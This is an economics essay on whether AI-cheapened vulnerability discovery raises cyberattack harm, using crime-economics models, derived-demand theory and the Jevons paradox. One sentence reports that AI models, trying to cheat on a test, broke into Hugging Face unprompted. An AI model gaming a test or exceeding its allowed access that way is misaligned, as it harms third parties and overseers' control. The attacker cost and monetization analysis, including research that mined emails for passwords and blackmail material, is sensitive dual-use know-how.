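# When cheaper discovery of harmful capabilities increases realized harm

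## The steps between finding a weakness and causing harm

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in a system built from it, that someone could use to make it act against its owner's wishes. Software makers look for vulnerabilities to fix them, while spies and criminals look for ones they can use. This work used to require scarce specialists. AI models now do much of it, often for hundreds of dollars per finding, and the number of findings has jumped. In June 2026, notable organizations published about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities, more than three times the highest monthly total before April, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress.

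A vulnerability harms no one until somebody uses it. One sat in the operating system OpenBSD for twenty-seven years before an AI model found it in 2026, and it could have caused harm in that time only if someone had noticed and exploited it. Finding a flaw is the first of several steps that lead to realized harm, meaning the losses that victims and bystanders suffer. Whether cheaper discovery leads to more harm depends on what the later steps cost, who is willing to take them, and what attackers earn from them.

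### An ordinary attack, stage by stage

A small criminal group might extort a company by breaking into its network, copying the files, locking the originals and demanding money. To break in, the group needs a vulnerability, perhaps in a remote-access product that thousands of companies use. Finding one takes skill at reading unfamiliar code and a lot of patience. The group can also buy one from someone who has both. The discovery cost is the money, time and skill needed to find or buy the vulnerability.

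The group may not need to discover a weakness itself. A zero-day is a vulnerability still unknown to the software's maker (the word can also mean an exploit that relies on one). An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, often with a fix available, but still open on systems that have not been updated. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days. Even before AI, criminals who used n-days needed almost no money or effort to discover them.

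The next step is to build an exploit, a working program or procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. This is a separate skill from finding the vulnerability, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating the two. Carlini and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had their model scan the core of the Linux operating system several thousand times. It found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered defences kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack.

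Once the group has an exploit, it chooses its victims: companies that run the product, can afford to pay, and are unlikely to provoke a determined police response. To get in, it needs servers that investigators cannot easily trace and a way past the victim's alarms. It then has to act inside an unfamiliar network, finding its way around and working out which files the company cannot do without. Choosing, getting in and acting together make up the operating cost, which is everything an attacker spends after the exploit exists and before cashing out. The last stage is monetization, turning access or stolen data into money the attacker can spend. For this group, that means negotiating, receiving the payment, and moving it somewhere useful without losing most of it or getting arrested.

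The group pays for discovery and exploit-building once and can use the result against many companies, but it pays most of its operating costs again for each victim. Suppose it has enough staff to handle four victims a month and knows ten usable ways to break in. If cheaper discovery gives it twenty ways, it still handles four victims a month. Staff are the binding constraint, the input that currently limits the number of attacks, so adding more of any other input changes little.

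Uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, needs the same care. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked a model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. This is very large uplift in finding weaknesses and building exploits, but it would not have helped those engineers collect a ransom.

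### What discovery costs now

The best-documented price comes from the OpenBSD search, in which Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected partners. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced the twenty-seven-year-old flaw, which would let an outsider crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only with hindsight. Nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed, so anyone searching for the flaw has to pay for the failed runs too.

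Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the total cost by the number of findings. Reading "several dozen" as 24 to 48, they get an upper bound of $417 to $833 per finding. This includes failed runs but not the cost of having people check whether a finding is real and matters. Some of the findings may be trivial.

Checking reports can cost more than searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 112 reports from an older model to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Every report described a real bug, according to Carlini and colleagues, but only 22 were accepted as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs between half an hour and two hours per report, which adds $255 to $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability. On these assumptions, which don't come from Mozilla's accounts, human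 checking costs about as much as the search, or more.

Results elsewhere have varied. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which fell as the company taught the model about the environment it was searching. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised a handful of false alarms. Epoch AI nonetheless thinks much of the model's advantage in discovery comes from raising fewer false alarms than its predecessors, which saves human time. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because Anthropic had backed its partners' searches with up to $100 million in credits. The surge in published vulnerabilities therefore reflects more spending as well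 as lower prices.

The $20,000 figure doesn't show that discovery has become cheaper, because Carlini and colleagues do not report what human specialists would have charged for the same search. Showing a fall in cost requires repeated measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives each model the same 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write, and by which developers charge). It then estimates the longest cyber task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) quotes the institute's February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. This is an indirect measure of the cost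 of discovery, because the tasks go beyond discovery and the price of a token varies between models.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring cost in a study of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens used in a successful exploit, not counting failed attempts, fell by about 70%, so the same computing budget produced roughly 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier.

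The steepest fall in cost appears in *The falling cost of a hack* (2026), by Xint, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. Xint tried generally available models on one critical flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. An early attempt took 25 hours and $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July, and another did so for about $4 in September. However, Xint already knew the flaw was there, and Pesoli and colleagues argue that rediscovering a known flaw is much easier than searching a large body of code without knowing whether it contains one. It is still believable that the cost of discovery is falling. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) found that ordinary general-purpose models, without the security specialization of the Mythos class, were already effective at discovery in searches of operating systems, device firmware and web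 applications.

Turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit also costs money. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 21 recent security fixes for Windows, and it built eight working exploits for $15,700, about $2,000 each. In November OpenAI did the same kind of work on a far larger scale. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports a cost of $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per exploit. Both efforts started from known vulnerabilities and produced exploits that raise a user's privileges on a machine where the user can already run programs, so an attacker would still need a separate way to get onto the machine.

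Xiao, Abbott and colleagues conclude that the binding constraint on n-day exploitation "is now just a few thousand dollars and API access", meaning paid access to a model. That seems right for building the exploit, but it goes too far as a claim about attacks, because they also list finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection as work that still takes time and resources. If attacks used to be limited by expertise in building exploits, removing that limit leaves them limited by one of those other stages.

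AI is making progress there as well, though the price of a single attempt can understate the price of a success. In AISI's tests, a run with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, but each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by only about the same amount, so hard tasks quickly become expensive. When Mythos Preview attacked a simulated corporate network in the spring, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Rob Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026), included the failed attempts and estimated $2,900 to $3,500 per success, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert at UK rates. That comparison was soon out of date, because by July two newer models could take over such networks consistently, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). AISI's caution about the spring test still applies.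 The simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there could not show that the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Two predictions

Many people conclude that cheaper discovery means more attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more efficient and so increase the "frequency and intensity of cyber threats". The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) that a tool that exploits flaws as well as finding them gives unsophisticated attackers abilities far beyond their understanding. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes an economic argument. An exploit costs about as much to build for an obscure program as for one with a hundred million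 users, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If that cost falls, neglected systems become worth attacking.

Some events have moved faster than the NCSC's forecast, which held that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, trying to cheat on a test, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face with no human directing them, using at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. By September Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

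The contrary prediction is that attackers already had more vulnerabilities than they used, so a larger supply changes little. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count in which only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 had confirmed exploitation by the end of that year. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers start from an outcome they want and take the easiest route to it. Most use a deceptive email, a stolen password or an n-day, so vulnerability research isn't what limits them. Saxe also points out that convincing AI text, cloned voices and fake video became almost free, but sees only gradual adoption of them. If more capability led to more attacks, each should have brought a flood of fraud or misinformation.

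A reader of the essay disputed that history, citing US figures for reported internet-crime losses of $4.2 billion in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025. The fivefold rise is some evidence against the claim that little happened, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, which began before capable chatbots were widely available. Saxe's claim also covers only most attackers and most of their work, so it allows for a minority who were held back by the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities.

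A shortage of AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 would not have settled the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting access to their strongest cyber capabilities. Epoch AI judged the effect up to July to be mainly defensive, but expected many more sophisticated attacks if those capabilities spread. The two predictions differ on whether discovery was what limited attackers in the first place. The answer can easily differ between an intelligence agency pursuing one hardened target and an extortion group that relies on n-days, vulnerabilities that have already been disclosed.

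### Why attacks may be few

If something other than discovery limits the number of attacks, it matters a good deal what that something is.

A shortage of people who want to attack may limit the harm. Someone with no wish to attack won't use an exploit however easy it is to get, so easier access matters a lot only where there is latent demand, meaning people who already want to do the harmful thing and are held back only by its cost or difficulty.

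The cost of carrying out attacks may limit harm. In that case, willing attackers know of more weaknesses than they have the staff and infrastructure to exploit, and cheaper discovery only adds to the weaknesses they can't use. This limit could loosen even if attackers' motives stay the same, because the models that find vulnerabilities can also do some of the work of carrying out attacks.

Attackers may also struggle to collect the proceeds. If victims refuse to pay, or banks and police stop the money, attackers could break into many more companies and earn little more. But attackers' earnings are a poor guide to harm. Victims also bear the cost of halted work and rebuilt systems, so an extortion attempt that earns nothing can still ruin a company.

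A successful exploit of a smart contract sends the money directly to the attacker, who has no network to explore and nobody to negotiate with, so the steps after discovery cost almost nothing. Xiao, Killian and colleagues spent $3,476 running OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 contracts in simulation. It found two it could steal from, at a cost of $1,738 each, including the failed runs. The average theft was $1,847, leaving an average profit of $109. Four days after the researchers' agents discovered one of the flaws, a real attacker found it independently and stole about $1,000.

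## How much a fall in discovery cost raises the number of attacks

Cheaper discovery leads to more attacks only if it changes somebody's decision about whether to attack. Economists usually model that decision as Becker did in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). A person commits an offence if the expected benefit, allowing for the risk of conviction and punishment, exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. On this view, criminals may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. The number of offences depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment, and a catch-all term for everything else, such as the income available from honest work.

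Ehrlich (1996), in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, defines the net return from an offense as the expected loot minus the direct costs of getting it, the wage the offender gives up, and the penalty multiplied by the probability of conviction. A person offends if this net return exceeds a personal threshold, which is higher for people with a stronger distaste for crime. Discovery is one of several direct costs, so an attack can stay unattractive even when discovery is free.

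### When an attack is worth making

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to a single cyberattack. The attacker's expected payoff is *p* × *V* − *C*, where *p* is the probability of success, *V* is what a successful attack earns and *C* is what the attack costs. The expected payoff is positive when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *V*.

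Suppose a campaign costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of earning $450,000. Its expected earnings are $90,000, so a rational attacker would not run it. If the cost falls to $82,000, the campaign becomes worthwhile. A campaign with expected earnings of $75,000 is not worthwhile at either cost, and one with expected earnings of $150,000 is worthwhile at both. The lower cost changes the decision only for campaigns with expected earnings between $82,000 and $100,000.

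Guo and colleagues infer that AI will increase attacks because they expect automation to raise the extra probability of success that each additional dollar buys, which would make some targets worth attacking that used to cost too much. With defences held fixed, they are right about the direction, since any attack that was already profitable stays profitable when the same spending brings more success. But the increase could be tiny if few potential attacks are close to breaking even, and the formula doesn't show how many are. The formula also uses a single number for the cost of an attack. Discovery is only part of that cost, so a tool that makes discovery ten times cheaper doesn't make the whole attack ten times cheaper.

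In Ehrlich's market for offences, more crime also leads potential victims to spend more on protection, which raises offenders' direct costs and cancels part of the increase. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacking becomes unprofitable when the probability of blocking an attack exceeds 1 − *C* ÷ *V*. For the campaign above, that threshold is 78% when the campaign costs $100,000 and 82% when it costs $82,000. If the cost fell to $10,000, defenders would have to block 98% of attempts.

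*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes the possibility that the attacker's AI weakens the defender's. Heavier investment in defence then gives attackers more reason to invest in AI, because there is more defence to weaken. Guo and colleagues expect attackers to improve faster than defenders at first, so attacks succeed more often even as both sides spend more. That forecast may be right, but it rests on their judgement of how slowly organizations install fixes and doesn't follow from the payoff formula.

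### Discovery's share of the cost

How much a fall in discovery cost reduces the cost of an attack depends on discovery's share of the total. Suppose the campaign's $100,000 cost consists of $20,000 for discovery (finding a vulnerability and building the exploit), $50,000 for operations and $30,000 for cashing out. These are round numbers for illustration, and real campaigns vary widely. If discovery becomes 90% cheaper, its cost falls to $2,000 and the cost of the whole campaign falls by 18%, to $82,000.

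How many more attacks this produces depends on the elasticity of attacks, which here means the percentage change in their number for a one percent change in their cost. Write *s* for discovery's share of total cost, *x* for the fraction by which discovery cost falls, and *e* for the elasticity, assumed to be the same at every level of cost. Then:

attacks after ÷ attacks before = (1 − *sx*)⁻ᵉ

Attacks rise by about 10% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 49% with an elasticity of 2. If every stage of the campaign became 90% cheaper, there would be about 3.2 times and 100 times as many attacks, respectively. Past changes in the cost of particular crimes give some evidence on which elasticity is realistic. The table shows how the result changes with discovery's share of the total cost.

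| Discovery's share of total cost | Fall in total cost when discovery becomes 90% cheaper | Attacks, elasticity 0.5 | Attacks, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.02 times as many | 1.10 times as many |
| 20% | 18% | 1.10 times | 1.49 times |
| 50% | 45% | 1.35 times | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 72% | 1.9 times | 13 times |
| 100% | 90% | 3.2 times | 100 times |

Theft from a smart contract belongs near the bottom of the table because discovery is almost the thief's only expense. An extortion group that relies on n-days (vulnerabilities that are already publicly known) belongs near the top because it spends little on discovery.

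If the other stages cost the same as before, discovery's share of the total cost also limits how much cheaper discovery can increase attacks. Free discovery would cut the cost of this campaign by 20%, which would raise the number of attacks by 12% at the lower elasticity and 56% at the higher one. Most of that increase comes from the first reductions in discovery cost. Once discovery costs $2,000, it makes up only 2.4% of the campaign's cost, so a further 90% fall saves $1,800 and raises attacks by between 1% and 5%.

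Counting only what attackers pay out overstates discovery's share of the cost of an attack. Becker and Ehrlich also count forgone wages and the risk of punishment. Suppose the members of the group could have earned $60,000 honestly in the same months, and face a 2% risk of a punishment they would pay $2 million to avoid. Adding the wages and $40,000 in expected punishment brings the full cost to $200,000. Discovery is 10% of that, so making it 90% cheaper cuts the full cost by 9%.

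Discovery's share of the cost also depends on how many victims the group attacks with the same exploit. If the campaign has twenty victims, discovery costs $1,000 per victim and everything else costs $4,000. A twenty-first victim would add $4,000 in other costs but no discovery cost. Cheaper discovery therefore gives a group more reason to start a campaign, but no more reason to add victims to one it is already running.

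### Replacing other work with discovery

Economists have much the same rule for ordinary industries. Builders want plasterers because people want houses, so the demand for plasterers derives from the demand for houses. Marshall pointed out in *Principles of Economics* that plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, so raising them has little effect on how many houses people buy.

The economist John Hicks later developed Marshall's argument into the Hicks–Marshall rules of derived demand. According to UC Davis' *4A. Hicks Marshall Laws of Derived Demand*, employers' demand for labour responds strongly to its cost when customers are sensitive to the product's price, when other inputs can easily replace labour, when the supply of those inputs is elastic, and when labour makes up a large share of total cost. The same rules apply to any input, including discovery.

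In *Notes on Labor Demand*, Angrist (2017) writes the size of the response of an input's use to its price as (1 − *s*)σ + *s*η. *s* is again the input's share of cost, σ measures how easily inputs replace one another, and η measures how strongly demand for the product responds to the product's price. If the input is discovery and the product is attacks, η is the elasticity of attacks, and the second term, *s*η, is the cost-share rule for a small change in price. The first term covers substitution, in which attackers use more discovery per attack and less of other inputs.

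This makes it risky to infer the number of attacks from the number of vulnerabilities that attackers find or buy. If the share is 20%, σ is 1 and η is 0.5, a 1% fall in the price of discovery raises attackers' use of discovery by 0.9% but the number of attacks by only 0.1%. Peirson (1988) explains in *The Importance of Being Unimportant* that Hicks qualified the small-share rule by showing that a larger share makes demand for an input more elastic only if η is greater than σ. This condition applies to how much discovery attackers use. The effect on attacks, *s*η, grows with the share whether or not η is greater than σ.

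Substitution can also reduce the cost of a campaign by more than 20%. An attacker with many vulnerabilities to choose from might pick one that opens a valuable system directly, which avoids the work of deceiving employees or exploring a network. If σ is 1, making discovery 90% cheaper reduces the campaign's cost to about $63,000, compared with $82,000 without substitution. The attacker uses about six times as much discovery, spends $12,600 on it, and cuts other spending from $80,000 to about $50,000. Attacks rise by 26% at the lower elasticity and by 151% at the higher one.

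These figures come from recalculating the cost of the whole campaign. Angrist's formula is reliable only for small changes, because each input's share of the cost can change. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* attributes an error in the usual derivations to the assumption that these shares stay constant. In the campaign with no substitution, discovery's share of the cost fell from 20% to 2.4%.

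### When another input is the limit

Substitution has limits because attackers still need to launder payments, however many vulnerabilities they find. In the extreme case, which economists call fixed proportions, σ is zero and every attack needs a fixed amount of each input. If attackers can buy as much of the other inputs as they like at a steady price, the original 18% saving still applies and the number of attacks still rises. If one of those inputs is in short supply, cheaper discovery may add no attacks.

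Relaxing one limit on the number of attacks can also make another one binding. Suppose a group has enough vulnerabilities for twenty campaigns a year, enough staff for eight, and enough launderers for five. It runs five campaigns, and doubling its launderers would raise that to eight, the most its staff can handle. Cheaper discovery would make each campaign more profitable but wouldn't increase the number of campaigns, because the group already has more vulnerabilities than it can use.

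Higher profits might eventually attract more launderers, but until then attackers have to compete for the existing ones, much as the builders in Marshall's example bid against one another for scarce plasterers. Suppose cheaper discovery cut the cost of a $100,000 campaign by $18,000. If the price of cashing out then rose from $30,000 to $48,000, launderers would collect the whole saving and the campaign would cost $100,000 again.

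AI could also loosen the later limits. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that a shortage of skilled people, not of targets, used to limit attacks. To show that weak targets are common, they cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They expect AI to take over decisions during an attack, coach beginners, and remove the habits and reused tools that investigators use to recognize attackers. Removing these clues would lower the probability of conviction in Becker's model. These predictions are plausible, but they are based on how attacks used to work, and Murphy and Stone have not measured an increase.

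*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) comes closer to the case in which every stage gets cheaper. A complete run of its prototype, which automates an extortion attack, cost about $0.70 in model fees. That figure doesn't cover collecting and laundering a payment. If AI made both discovery and operations 90% cheaper but left cashing out at $30,000, the campaign would cost $37,000, and attacks would rise by 64% at the lower elasticity and about sevenfold at the higher one. Cashing out would make up four-fifths of the remaining cost, so making the earlier stages even cheaper would save little.

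### People who could not attack before

The cost-share rule works for people who already attack, but not for people who could not obtain a vulnerability at any price because they lacked the skill to find one and knew nobody who would sell them one. These people made no attacks, so the average does not include their costs. An elasticity cannot describe their response either, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

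Suppose 100 groups each run one campaign a year at the costs above. With an elasticity of 0.5, cheaper discovery raises the total to about 110. But suppose another 1,000 people wanted to attack and lacked only the ability to find a vulnerability. If 5% of them now run one campaign each, the total rises to about 160, which is a 60% increase rather than the 10% calculated from the elasticity alone.

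Ehrlich's thresholds explain why this can happen even if existing offenders don't react. When the return from crime rises, it passes some people's thresholds and they enter. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) explicitly models entry by attackers on future mobile networks. Each type of attacker attacks only if the gains exceed the fixed cost of developing an attack and the expected cost of being identified. In this model, a lower development cost brings in new types of attacker but doesn't change how much effort the existing ones make. A lower cost of effort brings in new types and also changes the effort of existing ones.

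The entrants still have to run the attack and collect the money. Someone with $5,000 can't mount a campaign whose remaining stages cost $80,000, however cheap the exploit is. The cost of discovery keeps out only people who could afford the other stages, so entry should matter most for attacks whose later stages are cheap. AI may also bring in people with less to lose. Murphy and Stone suggest that well-paid software jobs have drawn many capable people away from crime. A beginner who becomes capable of an attack through AI may have no such salary to give up.

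*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, using nine attack scenarios. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and a language model playing five different security experts did so for all nine. With the AI available in late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven scenarios. Attempts per attacker were never the largest source of change, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. In the ransomware scenarios, AI was estimated to add more attackers against small companies but few against large ones.

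Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative, and they should be treated as no more than that, since they are estimates, mostly from a language model. In the one scenario that both the model and human experts assessed, the experts expected much larger increases in harm, in places more than ten times as large. Separating existing attackers from new entrants is still useful, because a forecast based only on existing attackers would miss the entrants.

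### From attacks to harm

Realized harm is the number of attacks times the share that succeed times the average loss per successful attack. Cheaper discovery can change all three, so harm may not rise in proportion to the number of attacks.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, of which 10% succeed, with an average loss of $500,000. The harm is $50 million. If beginners add 490 attacks, of which 2% succeed, with an average loss of $50,000, the number of attacks rises by 49%. But the beginners' ten or so successes add only about $500,000 in losses, so harm rises by about 1%. Counting attacks would therefore greatly overstate the increase in harm.

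Harm can also rise without any extra attacks. A group with too few staff to run more campaigns can still use a larger supply of vulnerabilities to pick one that is more reliable or gives access to a more valuable target. However, a better vulnerability improves only some of the steps in an attack. Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of completing each necessary step, given the one before. If an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time. Making the first step certain raises that to 13%.

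The loss per success varies most of all, and it can be thousands of times what the attackers earn. Murphy and Stone describe the 2017 WannaCry attack, which spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The attackers' Bitcoin address received about $250,000. They did not need to discover the vulnerability, because someone had leaked an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept for years. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

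## The Jevons argument and targets that become worth attacking

Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether using a resource more efficiently makes people use less of it. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons argued that saving coal in British industry would lead industry to burn more of it. Many people in Britain at the time hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the country's coal last longer, a hope Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas." People now use the same argument to predict the effects of cheap AI, but it is easy to misapply to cyberattacks.

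### Coal, iron and steam

Jevons used blast furnaces as his example. An industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the old ones save. Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, and that their total coal use then grew tenfold, so they must have made more than thirty times as much iron. Other factors also contributed to this growth, which a writer Jevons quotes attributes only "in some part" to better furnaces.

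Jevons also used steam engines as an example. The first practical one, Thomas Savery's, wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers got about ten times as much work from the same coal, and previously unprofitable uses became profitable. Jevons expected the steam plough, then hardly cheaper than a horse, to follow.

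Jevons left household coal, about a third of the total, out of the argument. Coal that families saved would mostly remain for later generations.

### How much of the saving is lost

The rebound is the extra use that follows an efficiency improvement. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) defines it as 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving). If better furnaces could save 100 tons of coal at the old level of output but save only 70, the rebound is 30%. A rebound above 100% means that total use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

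Rebound can be direct or indirect. *Chasing our tails?* (Sorrell, 2011) gives the example of a driver who buys a more efficient car. The rebound is direct if the driver travels further because each mile is cheaper, and indirect if the driver spends the savings on a flight to Spain, which also burns fuel.

The modern version of Jevons's claim, the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate, holds that better energy efficiency raises energy use across the economy. The UK Energy Research Centre examined it in a review of more than 500 studies and reports. Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, found weaknesses in the case for it and called the paradox extremely difficult to test. According to Stern, Sorrell thought there was too little evidence to say whether backfire is common, but that rebound was probably larger than people usually assumed.

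Direct rebound tends to be modest, according to Stern. Estimates for the whole economy vary far more. A 2013 article in *Nature* put the rebound at 60% at most, while two later studies that tried to include the effects on all prices and industries found about 100%. Theory doesn't narrow the range much. In one standard model, the short-run rebound is σ ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is energy's share of costs and σ is again the ease of substitution. If energy is 10% of costs, a σ of 0.7 gives a rebound of 78% and a σ of 0.95 gives 106%. Stern considers both values of σ possible.

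Fix (2024), in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*, disagrees and calls the evidence for backfire overwhelming. Efficiency and energy use have often risen together, but economies were also growing for other reasons, and Stern warns that historical comparisons can't show how much of the increase efficiency caused. A rebound of around 100% is possible for energy, but nobody has established it as a general rule, and there is no reason to apply the number to software.

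### More attacks without a Jevons effect

People want coal for the service it provides, such as heat or motion. If each ton provides twice as much of the service, and the service therefore costs half as much, total coal use rises only if people want more than twice as much of the service. The direct part of the argument therefore requires the price elasticity of demand for the service to be greater than one. With an elasticity of 0.5, people use 41% more of the service and 29% less coal. With an elasticity of 2, they use four times as much of the service and twice as much coal.

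Jevons worried about running out of coal, so he cared about the input. With cyberattacks, the input is the money, computing and expert time spent on discovery, which harms nobody. The harm comes from the attacks themselves, which can rise at any elasticity above zero, even while total spending on discovery falls.

In the campaign from the previous section, discovery accounted for $20,000 of the $100,000 total cost. When discovery became 90% cheaper, an elasticity of 2 raised the number of campaigns from 100 to 149. Attacks increased without a Jevons effect, since total spending on discovery fell from $2 million to about $300,000.

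So we can't infer from a rise in attacks that Jevons was right about discovery, or from evidence that demand for discovery is inelastic that attacks will stay level.

In a true Jevons effect, total spending on discovery would rise as the price of each finding fell. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a similar effect for AI services in general. As the price of a token falls, firms switch from single questions to multi-step agents, which use so many more tokens that the firms' total bill rises. The same could happen with discovery, since anyone who can afford one search of a program can soon afford a thousand. But this is a theoretical result about firms' spending on AI, not about crime.

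The data from 2026 don't settle the question either. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month. That is a large rise in output, but the partners had credits from Anthropic, so we can't tell what they would have spent at market prices.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns against treating Jevons's argument as a law. It discusses Jev, an automated evaluation system whose maker, TypeSafe, chose the name to suggest that people would find new uses for cheaper machine intelligence. The paper hypothesizes that total use rises if the fall in cost is large, latent demand is substantial, and other costs don't dominate. All three conditions also make sense for discovering harmful capabilities, but the third often fails for attackers because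 they still have to pay for the rest of the attack.

Demand for discovery can also saturate, as it has for an extortion group that has enough vulnerabilities but too few staff. For defenders, the limit is the number of vulnerabilities left to find. Murphy and Stone point out that a program that never changes contains a finite number, so a defender could in principle find them all and stop looking. Real programs change constantly, so some of that demand remains.

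### The fixed cost of an exploit

Jevons's example of Savery's engine applies to cybercrime better than his example of the blast furnace. A use that is unprofitable at one cost can become profitable at a lower one, and some software may have escaped attack because attacking it was unprofitable.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make this argument with a simple model of a criminal group that wants money and is short of time. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In their model:

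value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

The last term is the same however many victims the group reaches, which is why attackers have concentrated on popular software. Dividing this fixed cost by the profit per victim gives the number of victims the group needs to break even.

AI can lower that number by making the exploit cheaper or by raising the profit per victim. Carlini and colleagues tested the second possibility on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool searched them all for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its results were correct, but searching with even the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated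 that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

They also looked for material a blackmailer could use. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each employee's correspondence and correctly identified one who was having an affair. Running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or perhaps $20 to $50 per employee.

An attacker has to pay this reading cost again for every victim, so the number of victims needed to break even is very sensitive to it. A blackmailer who collects an average of $31 from each victim and spends $30 reading their files keeps $1, and needs 50,000 victims to pay for a $50,000 exploit. If reading costs $3, the blackmailer keeps $28 and needs about 1,800. The experiment doesn't show what a real victim would pay, and its emails are more than twenty years old, from a time when people sent passwords by email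 more often.

To test whether AI makes exploits for obscure software cheaper, Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported problems in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were highly severe. The search cost $270, or $90 for each highly severe flaw, not counting the cost of checking the results or building an exploit. Only one of the developers they contacted replied and fixed the problem, so vulnerabilities in obscure software that are cheap to find may stay open for a long time.

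The researchers thought even $90 was too much. They noted that companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 to people who reported a flaw of this type. For a company with a million users, that is a twentieth of a cent per user, so the same flaw in an extension with 1,000 users would be worth about 50 cents. This suggests that an ordinary user of an obscure product may be worth very little to a criminal, although a reward isn't the same as a criminal's profit.

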